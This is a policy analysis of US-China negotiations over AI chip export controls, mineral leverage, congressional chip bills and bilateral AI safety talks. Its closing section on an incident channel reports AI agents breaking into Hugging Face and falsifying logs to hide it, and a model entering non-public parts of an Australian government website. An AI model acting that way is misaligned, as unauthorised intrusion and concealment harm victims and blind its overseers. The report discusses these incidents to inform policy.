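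The argument also assumes that the target can build a substitute. Restricting AI chips increases demand for Huawei's, but restricting lithography machines and memory limits how many Huawei can make. With both sets of controls in place, Chinese buyers may face higher prices and longer waits. McGuire concludes that Huawei's difficulties are evidence that the controls are working. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls should be judged by the gap in computing power for AI, since holding back Chinese chipmaking was only a means to that end.

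Epoch AI's figures support this argument up to about 2030. After that, Huawei hopes to overcome its lithography problem by stacking two layers of circuits in one AI chip. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of these tools, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Washington could ask the Dutch government to restrict the tools, but Huawei's suppliers will own more of them the longer it waits.

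China can similarly slow American efforts to replace its rare earth supply. Its suspended controls of October 2025 also cover equipment for processing rare earths. If Beijing reinstated only the equipment controls, American factories would still get their magnets for now, but new refineries outside China could take longer to open.

### Whose dependence will fall first?

American dependence on Chinese magnets will probably fall first, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. The quantities are small, companies outside China already know how to make magnets, and the US government has guaranteed a price. China would have to learn to build machines that only one company in the world can make, and few analysts expect that before the mid-2030s. Gallium is less predictable, because few aluminium refineries outside China seem to have found it worthwhile to recover the metal.

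Huawei very probably won't match Nvidia by 2030, because the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of five or more. The American dates are much less certain because they depend on a handful of projects, and delays of a year or two are normal in mining and refining. It is also unclear how much China's dependence will matter to Beijing, since Chinese developers have kept their models close to the frontier with far fewer chips.

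If this timetable is roughly right, China's mineral leverage is strongest now, and a long truce would mainly help Washington by giving it time to finish its factories. Yet according to Greer, Beijing wanted a longer extension in September. Chinese officials may doubt that the American projects will open on time, or they may think Huawei needs the truce more than those projects do.

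## How do domestic politics widen or narrow what each government can concede?

Beijing may also have wanted a longer truce as protection against American politics. The extension runs out on 10 January, a week after Democrats take over both chambers of Congress, and Democratic leaders want tighter chip controls. Trump's own cabinet is split over how much technology to sell to China. By Putnam's theory, such opposition could help American negotiators, because they could credibly say they can't offer more. But it could also convince Beijing that American promises aren't worth making concessions for. Xi also has to prepare for a Party congress in 2027 and protect China's chip industry.

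### Who decides in Washington

The president has most of the formal power over chip sales. Congress gave the executive branch authority over export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Trump needed no vote to reopen H200 sales. The Commerce Department writes the rules and issues the licences, so its secretary, Howard Lutnick, can also hold up a measure by doing nothing.

Formally, Commerce has less control over the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. BIS regulations let a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, add a company by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the listings. Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, a cloud company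 in Singapore, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to the Associated Press.

*Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) says Bessent leads a camp that wants to cut China off from advanced American technology, while Lutnick leads one that wants to sell China enough of it to make China dependent. The division is less clear in practice. Bessent said in 2025 that he had used the H20 controls as leverage in trade talks, which implies that he was willing to relax them in exchange for concessions. Lutnick's department also put strict conditions on the H200.

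Nvidia has influence in Washington partly because its share price moves the whole stock market. Jensen Huang was also a trusted White House adviser on AI and a large donor to Trump's ballroom project, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*. American AI laboratories buy the same chips, so they have a commercial reason to want fewer sold to China. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued publicly for strict controls since at least January 2025, mainly on security grounds. Nvidia's position prevailed over his on both the H20 and H200 chips.

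Congress can pass a law to take back some of the power it delegated, but it has not yet done so for AI chips. Without such a law, its members can hold hearings, demand documents and object.

### The chip bills

Lawmakers have proposed five main bills on China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on AI chips before companies sell them to China | Negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill |
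| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce require licences for renting out controlled chips | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check that exported chips haven't gone to a forbidden buyer | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |

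Congress has passed the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year for more than half a century, so a measure that might never get its own vote can become law as part of it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort in 2025, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the bill. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who sponsored the act, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. A weaker form of his idea survived in the H200 rule of January 2026, which requires exporters to show that sales to China won't delay American orders.

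The effort to attach this year's chip bills to the defence bill began well before the Nvidia scandal. Beijing was already denouncing it in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on China while Xi was visiting Washington. The House's version of the defence bill had no comparable chip provisions, so the two chambers had to negotiate.

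On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three bills. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the bills had changed very little. The final text had not come out yet, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

Trump could veto the package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign it because he wants the military spending and money for the war in Iran. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him.

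How far the AI OVERWATCH Act would limit Trump depends on which version passes. The version first introduced in the House would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Trump would probably veto such a resolution, since his own administration would have decided to approve the licence. Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

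This version would rarely stop a sale, but it would make approvals harder to hide and give opponents a month to object. The House Foreign Affairs Committee supported it 42 to 2 in January. A proposed Senate amendment would go further by banning exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. Under a ban, Trump could not offer Beijing those chips unless Congress changed the law.

The Chip Security Act is mainly about enforcement. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the text a House committee passed in March gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location, or just periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first.

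Industry objects to all three measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed chip-security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and he now thinks the law damaged the American satellite industry.

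The satellite case also shows how long a statutory restriction can last. Congress did not give the president back the power to relax those rules until 2013, whereas the administration reversed its own H20 ban in three months. If lawmakers write chip limits into law, Washington's threat to keep them becomes very credible, but American negotiators lose much of their ability to offer to relax them.

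### What happened in November 2026

The order of events matters for judging why the administration restricted remote access when it did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 8 November | Jensen Huang admits an affair with a former Megaspeed executive |
| 12 November | Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 13 November | Bessent publicly blames Commerce for delays |
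| 16 November | BIS issues the remote-access rule, and Trump leaves for Asia |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang, and Commerce blacklists Megaspeed |
| 24 November | China extends its suspension of the minerals ban |

The executive, Alice Huang, is not related to Jensen Huang. American intelligence officials suspect she was working for China's Ministry of State Security, according to press reports, but nobody has proved it. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. CNN reported that officials disagreed about how strong the evidence was, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Beijing denies the allegation. Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he knew nothing about it.

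The accusations about chips matter more for the talks. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia processors and supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it also diverted restricted chips to China, which it strongly denies.

American officials had long known about the suspicions. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to a government statement described in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The New York Times reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed Trump in May 2026 about the intelligence on Alice Huang, which Reuters could not confirm. If the report is right, the intelligence alone did little to move the administration, which acted only once the story was public.

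Officials and journalists have given different reasons for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it." The New York Times reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. According to the government statement, the Justice Department had taken over the lead in a criminal investigation, which could also explain why Commerce waited.

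If Trump is right, the truce had been restraining American enforcement, and China was getting a concession that neither government announced. His remark is useful evidence because it is awkward for a president to say that diplomacy may have slowed action against suspected smuggling. But the remark also excused Lutnick, whom Trump wanted to keep in his cabinet, and Lutnick has not confirmed it.

Trump wanted Huang back almost immediately. Business Standard reported that he feared the resignation was driving down the stock market and that a Chinese company might hire Huang. Trump also had a personal stake, with Nvidia holdings worth $12.5 million to $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says outside managers run his portfolio and he has no say in it. Lutnick and Bessent helped persuade the board, although Bessent had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before.

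Semafor reported that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang. According to Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Nvidia said the board had relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" in deciding that Huang's return posed no security risk.

The president restored one of the strongest advocates of selling chips to China on the same day that his Commerce Department blacklisted one of Nvidia's former customers. His intervention also angered members of his own party. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the Megaspeed controversy "just the tip of the iceberg". Mediafax's *E ca și cum l-ai da afară pe Babe Ruth* reported that three Republican House committee chairmen promised to get answers about what they called the mass smuggling of Nvidia products.

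### Was the rule a bargaining move?

BIS issued its remote-access rule three days before Trump met Xi, and Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also suits bargaining because BIS can approve or refuse licences case by case, which gives Washington something to relax later.

But officials didn't behave as if they were bargaining. None said what China could do to get the rule softened. Trump also reportedly put off tougher limits before the trip. Chips did not come up in his opening remarks to Xi or in China's readout, though the two may have discussed them privately.

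Other evidence also suggests that the rule came out of the fight inside the administration. Commerce publicly attributed its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. Bessent had criticised Commerce in public three days earlier. Commerce was also under attack in the press for letting Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad for so long. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan told CNA that the dispute looked "less like a broader US-China confrontation and more like an internal power struggle".

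Officials had probably been working on the rule's contents for some time. It is long and technical, with thresholds, exemptions and special treatment for five countries, and nobody could have written it in the four days after Huang resigned. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by 11 November the White House had also added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act. The rule probably came out when it did because the scandal and the election made further delay embarrassing, and the summit may have made it less severe.

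The administration may also have wanted to act before Congress did, since a president can soften his own rule much more easily than a law. No official has given this as a reason. If it was the plan, it doesn't seem to have worked, because the bills kept advancing.

A rule that began as part of an internal dispute can still become useful in negotiations. The licence decisions due around 17 February will test this. If BIS approves more licences after China releases more yttrium, for example, the rule will have become a bargaining tool.

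### Self-reliance and its supporters in China

China's push for self-reliance in chips is much older than the current talks. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a third phase worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee made greater self-reliance in science and technology a main goal for 2026–30.

Beijing's policy of keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have to pay more for scarce American chips or rewrite their software for Chinese ones. In July 2026 the government decided to let some large companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s, which was something like a compromise between the two groups.

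In *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress said China's slowness to buy had held back chip sales more than American export controls had, because Beijing wants its companies to use Huawei's chips. For the same reason, Beijing has little reason to offer Washington concessions in return for the right to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

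Chipmaking equipment is different because Chinese factories still need foreign machines to become self-reliant. The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to those machines by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to follow American rules. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the same reporters that Beijing would see the act as infringing China's right to develop, which Xi has called a red line, and would "retaliate strongly".

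The policy therefore leaves Beijing fairly relaxed about some American limits and very firm about others. It may also be hard to reverse. Accepting large imports of American chips would hurt companies that invested because Xi told them to, and he might have to explain what would happen if Washington stopped the sales again. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society expects China to speed up its efforts to replace American chips after this episode, because it can't count on Trump's goodwill or on the next president.

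### Xi before the 2027 congress

Analysts widely expect Xi to win a fourth term as leader in 2027, when the Communist Party holds its five-yearly national congress to choose its leadership. The Straits Times describes the period before the congress as the closest thing China has to a campaign season. Purges continue at the top of the Party. On 24 November, the day China extended its minerals suspension, the authorities announced an investigation of a fourth member of the Politburo, the body of senior leaders just below the top. Xi has now moved against one in six of the 24 members the Party chose in 2022.

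China's leader has been able to remove so many senior people that he may face almost no opposition, in which case he could accept nearly any deal with Washington. But the purges may instead be a sign that he feels insecure and has to avoid looking weak. Nobody has shown that any of the investigations had to do with AI or trade.

The party congress could also make Xi either more or less willing to concede. He may want calm with Washington while he settles appointments at home, which would make a breakdown in the talks more damaging for him. He may also want to avoid any concession that rivals could use against him. In November, China answered the new chip rule with only a warning and kept the minerals suspension in place, which fits the first account better. But China could also have acted this way because it judged that waiting would win it more.

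There is very little evidence about debate inside the Chinese government. American newspapers have reported arguments in Trump's cabinet within days, and the two secretaries' own remarks have confirmed parts of those reports. Nothing comparable exists for China. Most accounts of Xi's thinking come from foreign analysts or from researchers at Chinese institutions, who have to be careful about what they say. The clearest sign of disagreement is indirect. It is the gap between what Chinese companies try to order and what regulators let them buy.

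### Why Beijing prefers to deal with Trump

Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking office. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials realise that divisions in Washington are behind the latest controls and want to protect their relationship with Trump. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times).

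Other analysts mostly agree. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line voices. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for China because it suggested that Trump believes in selling it technology whatever others in Washington want. Zhou Mi of MOFCOM's research institute came close to endorsing this view, saying that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was waiting patiently for Washington to decide what to do.

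If Beijing blamed the rule on Trump's subordinates and rivals, it had a reason not to punish him for it. Cutting off gallium in late November would have helped the people in Washington who already wanted to end chip sales. So the split in the cabinet may have spared the United States some of the retaliation it would have faced if Trump had announced the rule as his own policy.

China takes a risk by depending so much on Trump, who has two years left in office and has changed his mind about chips before. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of 2026 but warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

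### Did limits at home win better terms?

Putnam's theory predicts that Beijing would ask for less or concede more once American opposition had visibly grown. The weeks after 3 November are a reasonable test, because Chinese officials could see the election result and the progress of the chip bills.

Beijing conceded almost nothing new. The minerals extension continued an existing arrangement, and the Boeing order helped carry out a promise from May. There has been no sign of faster licensing for yttrium, the mineral whose supply American officials complain about most. China still wanted tariff cuts on its consumer goods before committing to buy more from American farmers, according to Guo Shan of Hutong Research.

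Beijing did not clearly lower its demands either. MOFCOM's response to the remote-access rule was sharper than its June protest over chip controls. China's readout did not mention chips, which could mean that Xi had decided not to press the matter, but it's just as likely that he wanted a friendly summit.

This is partly because Trump, unlike the American negotiators in the Panama Canal talks, has hardly tried to use Congress as an excuse. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, CNA reported. After implying that he can settle everything himself, he can't easily claim a few weeks later that Congress won't let him make a concession.

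Opposition in Congress is also hard to convert into Chinese concessions because those concessions are unlikely to end it. The chip bills would take effect whether or not China releases more rare earths. In late 2025 the White House helped to get the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill. It could in principle have offered China this help in exchange for something, but there is no evidence that it did. This year the bills survived the stage at which the White House usually asks for changes, so Trump may no longer be able to make such an offer.

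There is better evidence that American divisions make promises less credible. Guo told CNA that Trump's room "to deliver whatever he promised has declined after the midterms". From 3 January, Democrats and Republican critics of China could have enough votes to override a veto. If Trump offers better chips when he meets Xi at the G20 summit in mid-December, Beijing will have to consider whether Congress would let him deliver them. The same doubt already applied to his suggestion that China might buy Blackwells in two or three years.

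There are also reasons for doubt besides Congress. The two governments have discussed cutting tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, and Trump has been able to change many tariffs without a vote in Congress. But the deal had no start date after the Shenzhen summit. Guo told CNA that a broader deal was hard to discuss if the two sides could not manage even this small one.

Domestic divisions have sometimes let Washington concede more. The H20 sale appealed to officials who wanted magnets, to others who wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and to Nvidia, so they could support it without agreeing on why. By November 2026 political support had shifted against sales, and Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton professor, expected Huang's return to make Congress tighten the rules further.

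The theory applies even less well to China, because Xi can't plausibly say that a legislature will reject a deal. His government relies instead on publicly declared red lines, which are closer to Schelling's idea of commitment than to Putnam's idea that a deal needs domestic approval. These red lines may have had some effect on Trump, who keeps saying that he wants good relations, but they haven't stopped Congress, where support for the MATCH Act grew after Beijing condemned it.

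If the defence bill passes with the MATCH Act in it, Beijing will have to decide whether to enforce its red line. Retaliating would hurt the president it prefers to deal with, over a law he may not have been able to stop. If it does nothing, members of the new Congress will have less reason to take its next warning seriously.

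## What has each side agreed on frontier model safety, and what did it give up?

Nothing in the AI safety talks so far requires a vote in Congress or takes business away from a company in either country. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to discuss AI, and that each government should be able to warn the other of a serious incident. In November 2026 Bessent announced a further rule, on military operations, but China's account of the meeting doesn't mention it.

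### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held only one round before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came mainly from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither government announced any agreement.

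Biden and Xi got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, so there is little doubt about what they agreed.

China moved further than the United States to reach their November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same declaration in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. That September, China declined to endorse a document with similar nuclear language at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Agreeing two months later was a small concession, because nobody had shown that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles, and the statement included no means of verification. The United States made no visible concession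 in return, and sixteen days later it tightened its export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

### From Beijing to New York

AI came up again at the Beijing summit of May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says the leaders discussed AI and other technology issues "lightly", and that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. The agreement to hold government talks on AI became clear only the following Tuesday, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it, the South China Morning Post reported.

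Little happened in public for the next two months. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning a dialogue. Three days later China's foreign ministry said it was willing to work with Washington to carry out what the two presidents had agreed on AI, Xinhua reported.

On 20 September, during trade talks in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Five days later, the White House announced that Beijing had accepted.

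China's commerce ministry called the Manhattan session the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* carries a fuller Chinese version of the statement, which names He Lifeng and Bessent as the leads. The Geneva talks don't count as the first round by this count because diplomats and security officials held them outside the trade mechanism. Other Chinese accounts emphasise continuity. Li Yan, who heads a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, described the September agreement in HK01's *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* as an extension of the one reached near San Francisco.

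Bessent and He have the authority to trade concessions, which the diplomats in Geneva lacked. But if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue has no separate channel in which to continue.

### The two texts of September

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The two accounts are very close on AI. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and a paraphrase in Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*. The Chinese wording comes from Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

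| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To discuss risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
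| Terminology | Both sides will say "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies" | No such agreement among the AI items |

Both texts include the dialogue and the channel, and the only real disagreement is over the last row, the new term for artificial intelligence. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry said in a separate statement that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept using "artificial intelligence", which was a polite refusal. Beijing could have contradicted the White House's claim that both sides had agreed on the term, but it chose not to embarrass Trump over something that did China no harm.

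The name could still cause disputes, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. No incident so far would qualify for the channel under that definition. Bessent evidently uses the term more broadly, since he applies "SI" to present-day models, but the phrase "applicable technologies" lets each government decide which systems are covered. In a crisis, a government that had failed to give a warning could argue that the system involved wasn't "SI".

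Beijing may have conceded more on the form of the talks than on their name. On 28 September a foreign journalist suggested to Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that the arrangement looked more like Washington's approach than Beijing's. The journalist said Washington wanted an arrangement limited to safety and warnings, while China had called for broader rules written jointly by many countries. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He did not say that China had changed its position.

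China didn't have to give up its broader AI programme to accept a narrower one with Washington. In July it had signed up 28 countries, mostly developing ones, to AI partnerships at a conference in Shanghai. Talks with Washington add a second forum and give Beijing a status it values. In his White House speech, Xi described the two countries as AI powers with a shared responsibility to manage the technology.

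The American president was less enthusiastic about the agreement, telling reporters that China wanted to halt American progress and that the two leaders hadn't spent much time on the subject, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

### The military understanding of November

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on its military use. His description of it varied during the interview, as quoted by The Straits Times. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

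The first version is much broader than the others. Warships in both navies carry guns that can track and fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a human would be too slow. A rule covering "any military decisions" might forbid these guns if AI controlled them. A rule covering only the launch of major operations wouldn't affect them, and it would let an AI system choose individual targets after a general had approved the campaign.

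Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It reports that China's readout said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

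The evidence for a rule on military operations is one official's description of it in a television interview about the results of the president's trip. This is much weaker than the evidence for the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published. Still, the leaders probably did say something like the rule he described. A general promise of human control fits China's readout, and China had little reason to refuse a military version. It had already called for weapons to remain under human control in a December 2021 position paper.

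The United States would not have to change much either. A Defense Department directive of January 2023 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An agreement could become more demanding later if faster AI systems gave one military an advantage from leaving humans out of these decisions. The other side would then have very little basis for holding that military to a spoken understanding that exists in several versions.

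According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations on AI, but he didn't say which ones. Since he rejected global regulation on the same trip, he may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies.

### The round reported for 27 November

Besides the military understanding, the governments were supposed to hold the next round of their AI dialogue in November. UDN reported that both had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing for the round through the trade mechanism, discussing the agenda and who would attend. No official announcement of that date seems to exist. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) said that neither government had announced a separate date. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin,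 a Chinese business publication, still described the round as due that month.

No public record shows that the round took place. There is no readout, list of delegates or announcement of a new date. The two governments may have postponed it or met privately. They may also have decided that the Shenzhen summit was enough, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

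Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and announced its tariff plan in the last week of November, which made it an awkward time to meet. Neither government has publicly connected these events with the dialogue, and neither is known to have complained about a missed meeting. If they did miss the meeting, they missed the only deadline in the September agreement within about two months of making it.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover pre-release testing and ways of keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary listed neither topic. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University hoped for something more modest, and told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must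 do before they release a system. That would be a much bigger step because it concerns how companies behave.

### What the incident channel needs

Installing a hotline between Washington and Beijing is easier than making sure that whoever answers it knows what has happened and what they are allowed to say about it. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to assign technical staff and agree on when to notify each other, and the channel would last only if they protected sensitive information.

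| Requirement | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting duties for American companies | No general federal duty for AI incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires reports to a state office |
| Reporting duties for Chinese companies | Rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, but the rules aren't specific to AI |
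| An agreed threshold for warnings | None made public |
| Staff at each end | None named |
| Protection for sensitive information | No terms made public |

The White House has asked American companies to do some of the groundwork under a voluntary accord. Six have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to adopt minimum control standards by 31 January, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. But the terms, as Mediafax describes them, don't require companies to tell the government when the controls fail.

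An intrusion in July 2026 shows why reporting comes first. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. (An agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions on a computer by itself.) VOA, citing Reuters, says the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

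If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese platform, Chinese engineers would have seen a large, coordinated attack from American machines, with signs of an attempted cover-up. If Beijing had used the channel on 13 July to ask about it, American officials could truthfully have said that they knew nothing, and would have kept saying so for another week. Beijing might reasonably have thought they were lying. A reporting duty would not have helped until OpenAI knew what its agents had done, so the channel depends on companies monitoring their agents as well as on governments being willing to share what they learn.

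The threshold is also difficult to set. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. In a second incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records. Had the website been Chinese, the intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

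A low threshold would produce more warnings, and each would reveal something about the sender's models. With a high threshold, governments would not report smaller intrusions into official systems, which the other side could easily mistake for espionage. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a technical accident could look like an attack.

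Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that ordered an attack won't report it, and might even use the channel to pass it off as an accident. The receiving government would therefore want technical evidence, such as the agents' logs, which the sender would be reluctant to hand over.

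A useful warning might describe the software flaw through which an agent got in. Washington would hesitate to give Beijing details of a flaw that American companies had not yet repaired, since Chinese intelligence could exploit it. China also has reason to be cautious, because if it reported that a model from one of its leading developers had escaped control, American officials could use the report to justify new restrictions on that developer. Bessent, who leads the safety talks for the United States, also runs the Treasury. This makes China's worry more concrete, because the Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

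Even a well-designed channel works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But an AI channel under the trade mechanism wouldn't automatically benefit from that work.

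### Did the 2026 incidents bring about the talks?

The summer's break-ins cannot have prompted the dialogue itself, because Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold it, before the Australian intrusion in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July. China had also agreed to similar talks with Biden in 2023. Concern about the growing power of frontier models may have contributed to the May agreement, but neither government cited a particular event.

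Bessent proposed the incident channel two months after the Hugging Face attack, which was the sort of event the channel is meant for. Li Yan's article mentions models that had broken out of test environments and deceived people, and calls for a mechanism to notify the other government about such incidents. This suggests that Chinese specialists were also paying attention to them. Bessent explained his proposal in more general terms, saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

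Washington had reason to worry about misunderstanding because both intrusions involved an American company's models. American officials may well have wondered how Beijing would respond if the next victim were Chinese. That concern would explain why the United States made the proposal even though it leads in AI and would probably have more incidents to disclose, at least at first. This explanation is an inference from the timing, and no official has described the decision this way.

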